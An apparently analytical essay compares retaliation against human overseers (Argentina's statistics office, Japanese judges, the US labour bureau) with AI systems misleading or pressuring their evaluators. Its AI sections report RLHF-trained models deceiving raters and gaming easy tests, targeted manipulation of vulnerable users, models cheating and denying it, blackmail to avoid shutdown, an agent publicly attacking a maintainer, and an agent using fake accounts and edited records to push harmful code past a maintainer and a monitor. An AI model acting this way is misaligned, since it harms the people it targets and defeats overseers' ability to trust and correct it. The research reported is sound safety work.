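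An index built from a third of each day's online inflation closely resembles the official one. Cavallo therefore suspects that officials left the individual prices alone and changed the totals at the end of the calculation, which only a handful of people saw. If so, most of the staff could have kept collecting prices honestly, and the government needed to control only the few people who handled the final number. The case is strong evidence that years of false reporting followed the removals, but it provides little evidence about whether the remaining staff were afraid or whether their opinions mattered.

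### Fines for publishing other figures

The government also retaliated against people who ran back-checks. It wrote to private consultancies and to Bevacqua, who was now publishing her own estimates, accusing them of breaking a fair-trading law by selling false information. In 2011 it began fining her and several other economists up to $150,000, according to the American Statistical Association's *Politics and Statistics Collide in Argentina*. Cavallo reports that officials also threatened economists with jail, and that most of them stopped publishing. Seven provinces, which depended on the federal government for tax revenue, announced that they would stop publishing their own inflation estimates.

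Cavallo could continue because he worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collected his data remotely. A back-check is only useful against a powerful party if that party can't punish the people who do it.

### How the figures recovered

A new government took office in December 2015 and brought Bevacqua back as INDEC's technical director. She lost the post again on 16 February 2016, LatinNews reported. The institute's new director, Jorge Todesca, had asked her to resign. Both told radio stations that they had disagreed over how soon to resume publishing inflation figures, according to El Cronista. She wanted eight months, while he promised an index in the second quarter. Her second removal followed a dispute about timing rather than an adverse finding, although it too removed someone who was resisting a political timetable. Her successor, Fernando Cerro, had run INDEC's national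 accounts from 1999 to 2008, El Cronista reported.

INDEC resumed publishing a consumer price index in June 2016, and in November the International Monetary Fund lifted its formal censure of Argentina's data. Cavallo stopped publishing the Argentine index on his website, Inflación Verdadera, in February 2018 to concentrate on other work, which suggests less need for an outside check by then.

This recovery took months, though the turnover formula predicts years. INDEC didn't have to wait for retirements because the new government replaced the senior managers at once and wanted accurate figures. If Cavallo is right about how officials changed the index, the price collectors' work also needed less repair than the final calculation. Rebuilding the rest of the institute took longer than restarting one index.

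Most of the delay was the wait for a new government, which lasted almost nine years. The case therefore shows how quickly oversight can recover when those being overseen cooperate, but not how an office recovers if the same people stay in power and merely stop dismissing overseers.

### Where Japan sends its judges

Japan's lower-court judges change posts about every three years. The Secretariat, a personnel office staffed by judges, chooses their posts and decides how fast their pay rises. It answers to the Supreme Court, and the cabinet appoints that court's justices. The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) was in power from 1955 to 1993, so it chose nearly all of those justices.

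Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, tested whether judges who ruled against the government later received worse posts. They calculated how much of the decade after a ruling each judge spent in prestigious jobs, such as chief judge, and how much in branch offices, which are mostly in smaller cities. They examined three kinds of ruling:

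| Ruling against the government | Judges who made it | Estimated effect on the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's military or the US bases are unconstitutional | 5 of 47 | 40 points less time in prestigious jobs |
| Electoral districts are illegal (before 1984, when they favoured the LDP) | 7 of 89 | 61 points more time in branch offices |
| Injunction against the national government (1961–70) | 42 of 130 | 12 points less time in prestigious jobs per injunction |

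The real changes were smaller than these figures. The statistical method estimates an underlying score that can fall below 0% or rise above 100%, unlike the actual share of time spent in a job. In the sample on electoral districts, about three-quarters of the observations had no later time in a branch office.

The estimates are also imprecise. Ramseyer and Rasmusen tested only for harm to a career. Under the more common test for an effect in either direction, the results for the military and for injunctions would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for electoral districts would pass, but it depends on seven judges. The consistent pattern across disputes is more persuasive than any single estimate. Judges who refused injunctions against the national government had better careers afterwards, while injunctions against local governments, many of which the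 LDP did not control, made no difference.

### Ability, seniority or precedent

The judges who ruled against the government may have been less able or less senior, so Ramseyer and Rasmusen control for seniority, university, failed entrance exams, the number of opinions published and the quality of each judge's posts in the ten years before the ruling. More able and more senior judges did get better jobs, but lasting differences in ability can't easily explain why a judge's career got worse after a particular ruling.

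Haley (2003), in *The Japanese Judiciary*, makes a stronger objection. He argues that senior judges penalised colleagues for departing from Supreme Court precedent, and that nobody has shown a politician intervening in a posting. Ramseyer and Rasmusen reply that politicians had no need to intervene, because they had appointed people who knew what they wanted. They also point out that the penalty for striking down electoral districts disappeared once LDP leaders no longer needed the rural vote. But the Supreme Court changed its position during the same period, so Haley's explanation also predicts that the penalty would disappear. His explanation fits the injunctions less well, since higher courts reversed only five of them.

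In a companion study of 321 judges, *Why is the Japanese Conviction Rate so High?* (2001), Ramseyer and Rasmusen found that judges' careers suffered after acquittals based on legal interpretation, often in political cases, but not after acquittals because prosecutors had charged the wrong person. This result is consistent with judges being punished either for offending politicians or for breaking with precedent, because a ruling on the law is more likely to do both.

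If politicians were steering promotions, the LDP's loss of power in 1993 might have changed who got promoted. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2005), in *The Case for Managed Judges*, found "surprisingly little change". This slightly favours Haley, but the LDP returned to power within a year as part of a coalition, so the Secretariat had little time to adapt to a different government.

The evidence on political membership is weaker. Judges who had joined the Young Jurists League, a left-wing group, reached their first job with personnel duties about 11 months later than others. *Measuring Judicial Independence Reconsidered* (2015) criticizes such comparisons for mishandling judges who die, retire early or are still too junior for the job. In the 2001 analysis, Ramseyer and Rasmusen dropped 164 judges who left early and counted the departure of 83 others as a promotion. They argue that these choices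 understate the penalty, but the result is not statistically significant in another version of their model.

These studies measure penalties but do not test whether other judges became more cautious. The closest evidence is a count of published district court rulings that granted preliminary injunctions against government bodies. There were 20 from 1971 to 1980, about two a year, and 17 from 1981 to 1997, about one a year. Ramseyer and Rasmusen say judges issued fewer injunctions after the 1960s as a reasonable response to the penalties. But people may also have asked for fewer injunctions or had weaker cases. A better test would compare the share of similar requests that judges granted before and after a colleague received a bad posting.

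Ramseyer and Rasmusen also expect that lawyers who disagreed with the LDP chose other careers, which would be selective entry. They infer this from the incentives and did not measure who applied.

### A removal that judges protested

Researchers are more likely to study removals that did obvious damage, just as court papers overrepresent whistleblowers who lost their jobs. Argentina's case shows that removals can lead to years of false reporting, but a few selected cases cannot establish how often this happens. Cases in which oversight survived may show what protected it.

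Japan had a partial example in 1971, when senior judges left Yasuaki Miyamoto, an assistant judge who belonged to the Young Jurists League, off the list for reappointment and gave no reason. More than a third of Japan's judges protested openly, according to Haley, and the Secretariat refused nobody else reappointment in the three decades before Haley wrote.

Japanese courts went on to overturn established government policies during the 1970s, including in cases about pollution and electoral districts. In 1973 three judges in Sapporo held that the country's military was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court later rejected their view, but all three remained judges for more than 15 years.

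The protests probably helped by making it harder to dismiss another judge openly. Senior judges had also removed only one person, whereas Argentina's government replaced the team that produced the figure. But prominent rulings are an incomplete measure of judges' willingness to oppose the government. Haley writes that the Secretariat turned to giving worse postings to League members who acted on their convictions, and that this caused no public outcry. Judges may have remained willing to oppose the government in famous cases while becoming more careful in routine ones, which would also fit the small number of injunctions.

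### The US labour statistics dismissal

On August 1, 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). That day the bureau had reported weak job growth and sharply reduced its estimates for the two previous months. Trump justified the dismissal by saying that the figures were "rigged", as the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* recounts, but he offered no evidence.

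So far there is little sign of selective entry at the top of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had joined the bureau in 2015 (Mutikani 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*). He was on leave from the bureau and working at the White House when Trump chose him, so his background is reassuring but doesn't show how he will act under pressure.

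The dismissal appears to have damaged trust. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, found that measures of uncertainty about economic policy rose sharply afterwards. From this they estimate, very roughly, that preserving trust in official statistics is worth $25 for every dollar of the bureau's budget. Neither their study nor a June 2026 report by the Labor Department's inspector general tests whether the data became less accurate. The inspector general's report examined why the bureau had released some figures at the wrong time in 2024, according to Revell (2026) in *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*.

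The bureau partly checks its jobs figures each year by comparing its survey of employers with unemployment insurance tax records, which cover nearly all jobs. One of Trump's complaints was about a comparison that lowered an earlier jobs estimate by about 818,000. The bureau makes the comparison itself, but states collect the tax records, so secretly changing the results would require more people to cooperate than changing a single total did in Argentina.

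Even if the figures become less accurate, political pressure may not be the reason. Heckman (2026) reports in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* that the bureau has lost many staff and that experts expect replacing their knowledge to take time. The direction of the errors could help separate the two explanations. A staff shortage should produce estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, whereas political pressure should make them too favourable to the government most of the time.

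## AI systems that put pressure on their evaluators

Argentina's government could fire its statisticians, and Japan's Secretariat could send a judge to a branch office. An AI system usually has no such power over its evaluators, but it can persuade or mislead them into sincerely approving bad work. Secure pay and legal protection don't help evaluators notice faults, though they do help those who are afraid to report them. An AI system can also harm evaluators, for example by publishing an attack on someone who rejected its work.

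An AI system can do either without intending to. Developers train language models partly on approval: people score a model's answers, a second model often learns to imitate their scores, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Suppose an assistant fails to book a flight, and raters approve 30% of the replies that admit this. If the assistant claims success instead, raters who check give it a bad score and the rest approve. If one rater in five checks, 80% approve the false claim, so training makes false claims more common although nobody asked for them. Raters would have to check more than 70% of the claims before admitting the failure scored better.

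Training could reinforce threats if frightened raters gave higher scores, but models rarely get the chance to threaten a rater during training. A model that threatens someone later may instead have learned a more general behavior, such as removing obstacles to finishing a task.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the misleading effect on real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on approval. The researchers had 45 paid evaluators judge work that two small language models produced before and after this training, without telling them which was which. One model answered questions about a long text and argued for its answers. Its 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. The other model wrote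 computer programs. Its ten evaluators, who were engineering and computing students, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model once on general ratings from a public site where people compare chatbots and once on ratings of similar answers.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
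|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' work was hardly more correct than before. Anyone who tracked only approval would have concluded that they had improved.

The last column can also serve as a measure of strictness. Evaluators caught about 70% of the wrong programs before the training and 52% after it. In an inspector's office, that drop would look like strict staff growing timid or being replaced by lax staff. Here the same pool of people judged both versions, and nobody threatened them. They earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Inspectors' findings may therefore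 fall because the inspectors are being misled, as well as because of fear, turnover or short staffing.

In a pilot study of the programming task, evaluators mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. The trained model then wrote faulty programs that passed even the tests evaluators made up on the spot. Its programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators to rely on those tests. When answering questions, the trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers.

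Wen and colleagues defend rewarding a model for passing two easy tests on the grounds that the two-test score agreed with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The chatbot ratings used for the questions were also a common source of training data at the time. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The fault therefore lay mainly in what the training measured, and a back-check on the answers used for training would address it directly.

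The problem was harder to detect afterwards. A method that uses a model's internal activity had detected deliberately planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly, but did little better than guessing on these programs.

The experiment is now old, and it tested small models on two tasks with evaluators who had little time. More time or expertise might have protected the evaluators, but newer models produce work that takes experts much longer to check.

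### Singling out the users who can be swayed

A model has no information about the individual paid raters who judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on most of them. Users tell the model about themselves, so it can also learn tricks that work only on particular users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from such users, simulated by other language models, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

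The experiments covered four settings. In one, the assistant had to make a booking with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. In another, it talked with users about personal problems such as drug use, and some users rated it higher when it encouraged harmful habits. The other two covered advice on risky choices and political questions. The starting model had already had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds of training, it was claiming bookings that did not exist and encouraging harmful habits.

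In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the personal-problems setting with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It gave everyone else suitable advice.

If 2% of users receive harmful advice, an evaluator who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of it. An evaluator who writes her own test questions may do worse, because she is unlikely to pose as a gullible person who depends on the chatbot. On standard tests for flattery and offensive language, the model trained on users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored the same as the original model.

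Two remedies partly failed. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on those tests. The researchers also used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect.

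No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues call their risky-advice setting unrealistic. The 2% result depends less on realism, because it requires only that a few people reward answers that are bad for them.

In a similar case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered people and endorsed poor decisions. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believed had weakened other training signals that kept flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it. Nobody punished the testers, but OpenAI gave their criticism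 less weight than the approval of users whom the model had pleased.

Newer models can also mislead evaluators about how they obtained a result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave five of them cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. An evaluator who relied on a model's own account of its work would have scored some of these models too highly. The count includes any model that cheated at least once and doesn't measure how often each one did.

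### Users who leave

Feedback on a system can also improve because its critics stop using it. This would be a form of selective exit, although nobody removes the critics. Williams and colleagues' simulated users could not leave, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had a paid task to finish, so neither experiment could detect this effect.

Suppose half of an assistant's new users are critical and approve 40% of its replies, while the other half are easily pleased and approve 80%. Each month, 10% of the critical users leave, compared with 4% of the easily pleased users. By the turnover formula, the critical share of users settles at about 29%. Average approval rises from 60% to 69%, although the assistant has not changed. If the developer trains the next version on these ratings, it will suit the remaining users better, and critical users will have more reason to leave.

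Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) analysed this loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In their model, people are more likely to leave a system that makes more mistakes for them. As members of a group leave, the group's share of the data shrinks, the system learns less about the group, and it makes even more mistakes for those who stay. A system that at first treated two groups about equally could come to serve only one. Training that protected whichever group fared worst kept the smaller group from disappearing.

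People also seem to prefer returning to assistants that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants talked with AI models about personal conflicts. They gave higher ratings to the models that took their side, trusted them more and were more willing to use them again. Willingness to return is some evidence for the loop, though weaker than evidence of users actually leaving.

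The loop does not necessarily make the remaining users more lenient. An assistant that bluntly corrects people would lose those who want agreement and keep those who value criticism. Users also leave because of price and rival products. Departures cost a developer money, so it has a reason to ask departing users what was wrong, whereas a department has no such reason to question an inspector it has dismissed. Hashimoto and colleagues' results show that the mechanism can work, but the size of its effect in today's chatbots is unknown. A developer could measure it by paying a fixed panel of users to keep rating each version, including people who would otherwise have left.

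### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether AI systems would threaten people. In the best-known scenario, a model handled a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down and replace it that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the affair to blackmail him in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

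Anthropic wrote that the behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion, in a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints. The company added that it knew of no such case in real use, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. A handful of emails contained a threat, a deadline and a damaging secret, and the model had few ways other than blackmail to prevent its replacement. A model trained on a lot of fiction might simply continue the story in the obvious way. Anthropic agreed that the scenario was artificial and tested part of the objection by asking Claude Opus 4 to state whether the situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 7% of the runs where it stated that it was a test.

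If the model's statements reflected what drove its behaviour, this counts against the idea that it was only playing along with an obvious test. But the objection's more basic point still stands, because a 96% rate in a situation built to invite blackmail is weak evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary work, where such a combination of facts may almost never arise.

Newer models did much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a technical report published with the model in September 2025, described almost no misbehaviour in scenarios of this kind. But the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests. So part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

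The scenario is closer to intimidation than to retaliation, because the threat comes before the decision and is meant to prevent it. When such a threat works, there is no reprisal to count, as in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model. Unlike most overseers, the fictional executive decides the model's future himself instead of reporting on it to someone else.

### An attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

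In a real case in February 2026, an AI agent working under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code of Matplotlib, a free software library that scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to answer for contributions. The agent then published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice and speculated about his motives. It later posted an apology.

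Commentators disagreed about who was behind the attack. The agent's operator could have dictated the post and blamed the software, and outsiders had no way to check. Later that month, an anonymous person claiming to be the operator wrote that they had not ordered the post or read it before it appeared. But the agent's standing instructions had encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh thought the agent had probably acted without a direct order, though he could not rule one out.

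Whether the operator ordered the post matters more for deciding who is to blame than for the effect on the maintainer, Shambaugh, who had the same false accusations attached to his name either way. If the operator ordered it, a person retaliated and used an AI system to write the attack. If not, general instructions and a rejection were enough to produce the post, and the operator did not have to be angry.

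Easy retaliation also weakens the remedy that Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose, because intervening without a complaint protects overseers only if retaliation burdens whoever carries it out. An AI agent can write an attack with almost no effort or expense for its operator, so the operator would not mind wasting a few on overseers who had not complained.

Shambaugh published several accounts of what had happened, and the agent's code stayed out of Matplotlib. But he may not be typical. A maintainer who accepted an agent's code to avoid a public quarrel would have little reason to write about it, so the cases that become known will mostly involve people who resisted.

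### A safety test that reached real people

AISI's cybersecurity tests led to another incident in July 2026. The institute ran one exercise 122 times with seven models, asking each to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35.

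In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It created fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

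The institute's own choices made the incident possible. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also gave the agent the impression that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompt fully explains the behavior, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

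### Did the model know that its target was real?

During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainer as a "persona", as if he were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), a study by AISI, examined whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. A model on a long task works from a summary of its earlier steps, so they could add facts to that summary and see what the model did next.

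They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. Only an added section that explicitly ruled out the attack made a large difference, and even then Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

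A mistaken belief therefore can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", in which it argues for whatever lets it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about the maintainer. Mythos 5, for example, often concluded that he was an AI because his project contained a file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers also use them. Random mistakes would have pointed both ways, but all the clearly bad arguments pointed towards a simulated maintainer, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison.

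Williams and colleagues had found the same pattern two years earlier, when their models' written reasoning justified whatever the training had rewarded. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that rewarding finished tasks in training is the cause here too, but they call their evidence indirect because they don't have details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Such reasoning can also mislead an evaluator that is itself an AI. Developers use monitoring models to read other models' reasoning and flag dangerous actions. After a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, even though the monitor was not the model's target, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

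The institute then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises, each starting after several failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not try.

| Model | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
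| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if an attack were easier.

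The fall from Mythos 5 to Anthropic's later models is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it keeps to its intended limits) in only 2% of runs, whereas some later Anthropic models did so far more often. The later models may be safer, or they may behave well because they recognise the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

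GPT-6 Astra's score has a different weakness. It may overstate what the model would do to a real target, because in 89% of runs the model's reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence when a model suspects it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real maintainer whom it had called simulated.

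Evaluators of AI can't easily copy Gujarat's surprise back-checks, because the model may be able to tell from the test itself that it is being tested. Reviewing records of ordinary use would come closer to an unannounced visit.

### How much of this is retaliation

The cases fit the definition of retaliation, harm done because of an adverse finding, to very different degrees:

| Case | Adverse finding | Cost to the person judging | What that person did next |
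|---|---|---|---|
| Approval training (Wen and colleagues) | Rejected answers | None | Accepted more wrong answers |
| Blackmail tests | Planned replacement, not a finding | Threatened exposure | Nothing, as he was fictional |
| Matplotlib | Rejected code | Public attack | Spoke out and kept the code out |
| AISI's July test | Doubts about a code change | Deceptive pressure | Refused the code |

Only the Matplotlib case clearly fits the pattern of retaliation. Even there, the maintainer objected to who had submitted the code, not to any fault in it, and it is uncertain how much the operator contributed. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 used the fake accounts to win approval, not to punish a refusal, much as a company might press its auditor before the audit opinion is due. The maintainer was also judging one piece of code, while the institute was evaluating the model, and the agent did not attack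 the institute's own systems.

None of these cases shows pressure from an AI system silencing evaluators or getting them replaced by more lenient ones. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment reported fewer faults, but only because they noticed fewer. Shambaugh became more outspoken. AISI published its account of the incident within about a week, and in October it published a much longer study in which it criticised models from two developers.

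In response to the July incident, the institute immediately stopped the related tests. It now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring. These precautions are meant to prevent harm to outsiders, and the institute hopes to keep its tests realistic. But if tighter limits hide what a model would do on the open internet, later tests could find less, even though no evaluator has become timid. In September, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The developer made that decision, not the AI system, and the timing doesn't establish a connection with the incident. The institute's October results include Mythos 5.1.

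Volunteer maintainers are probably the evaluators agents could most easily drive away. Unlike paid inspectors, they lose no income if they tire of fake accounts and public attacks and quit. If those who reject agents' code receive most of the abuse, they will also have the most reason to quit. Public projects record who reviewed each change, so it would be possible to detect a pattern of strict reviewers leaving after such attacks.

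## Who can dismiss the evaluators of AI systems

The volunteers who maintain public software have no employer who could dismiss them, so an AI agent can only wear them down. Most other evaluators of AI depend on somebody for money or access, usually the company whose model they judge.

| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who controls access to the model | Who can drop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
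| Paid raters | A contracting firm | The developer, through the firm | The developer | The firm, or the developer by ending the contract |
| AI judge models | Whoever runs the evaluation, often the developer | The same | The same | The same, or the judge's provider by withdrawing it |
| Safety staff | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Outside testers | Usually the developer | The developer or the testers' donors | The developer | The developer, by not inviting them again |
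| Government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | The developer, usually voluntarily | The government, or the developer by withholding a model |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer, under a legal duty | The developer, by hiring another for the next audit |

### Raters who work through contractors

Many of the people who score and rewrite answers from Google's models work for GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how one of them, Ricardo Levario, lost his job. In January 2025 he and other union members sent their colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned the use of its social channels during working hours, and Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. GlobalLogic's head of human resources answered the complaint at 8:59 on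 a Monday morning, and the company had dismissed him by one o'clock that afternoon.

Fortune (2025) reported that a complaint to the US labour board said the dismissal "resulted in a chill" among his co-workers. But union membership tripled afterwards, according to Fraizer, so some colleagues became bolder. The board could not act that spring because President Trump had removed one of its members and it lacked a quorum.

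Levario had complained about working conditions, not about a fault in a model. The same is true of more than 200 GlobalLogic raters who were dismissed. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* links their dismissals to demands for better pay. These cases show that a contractor can remove raters within hours, but they are not evidence that raters lose work for judging a model harshly.

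Contractors also dismiss raters for good reasons. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that firms working for OpenAI had removed several people for letting AI do their rating. Another rater, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted choosing the worst answers to sabotage training. A developer that never removed any raters would train its models on ratings like these.

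The way firms remove raters is harder to defend. According to an internal document, reviewers of raters' work were not to explain why they suspected AI use, because raters could then hide it better. The signs included repetitive words and fast work, which an honest rater might also show. She would have trouble rebutting an unexplained charge. The contractors who spoke to Cox were not allowed to talk to the press.

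### Filtering raters for agreement

Developers can also lose sound critics by selecting raters who agree with one another. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, for an early model, OpenAI chose raters with a high rate of agreement (76%), while Anthropic's researchers saw only 63% agreement among theirs. Raters may agree because they are careful or because they share the same opinions.

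Suppose a firm checks its raters against 100 answers that the developer has already judged, and the developer was wrong about five of them. A rater who is right every time agrees with the developer on 95, while one who has learned to copy the developer's verdicts agrees on all 100. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic expects its content moderators to be 97% accurate. If a firm measured accuracy this way and set the same target, it would drop the better rater. This is selective exit, even though nobody meant to punish her and she may not have known she was dissenting.

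Checking whether a rater agrees with herself is a safer test. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many ratings express no real opinion, because people answer whatever they are asked. They recommend checks such as repeating a question in a later session. A rater who clicks at random will often contradict herself, but one who consistently disagrees with the others won't. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Whoever sets the filter therefore has considerable power over the verdicts, even when no rater changes her mind, though the reversals don't prove that the new verdicts are better.

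Consistency checks would not catch the saboteur, who could pick the worst answer every time. To catch the saboteur, a firm needs some questions whose answers anyone can verify, such as whether a program runs. Questions of value may have no such answer, and a filter for agreement then mostly removes people in the minority. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews earlier research that found majority voting can under-represent some social groups. According to work cited in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), models trained to keep each rater's view separate can outperform majority votes on subjective tasks.

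### Choosing an AI judge

AI models now do much of the judging, and developers choose them by similar methods. Anthropic compared 11 candidate judges for Bloom, its open-source tool for testing how models behave, against human labels on 40 transcripts. Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess* reports that the closest match was Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's own models. This method is reasonable, but if the people who wrote the labels overlooked something, the best match may be a judge that overlooks it too. Researchers can choose the model for each stage of Bloom, so a sceptic can rerun a test with a different judge.

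Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten judges made the same mistakes. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err together. The ten therefore carried about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges:

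10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a larger loss, for nine judges from seven model families.

Selecting judges only for their accuracy can produce a panel whose members make many of the same mistakes. On a general benchmark, recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues also combined six leading models with five much weaker ones. On a set of safety questions, the majority verdict of the six was right 67.3% of the time, and adding the weaker models raised this to 71.3%. A developer that kept only judges with high individual scores would have discarded those five. On the general benchmark, however, the three leading models were more accurate alone (93.3%) than the mixed group (91.5%), so a more diverse panel is sometimes less accurate.

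### Safety staff and the right to report

A developer's own safety staff depend on it for their jobs, yet they can still stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI accepted its staff's adverse finding and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

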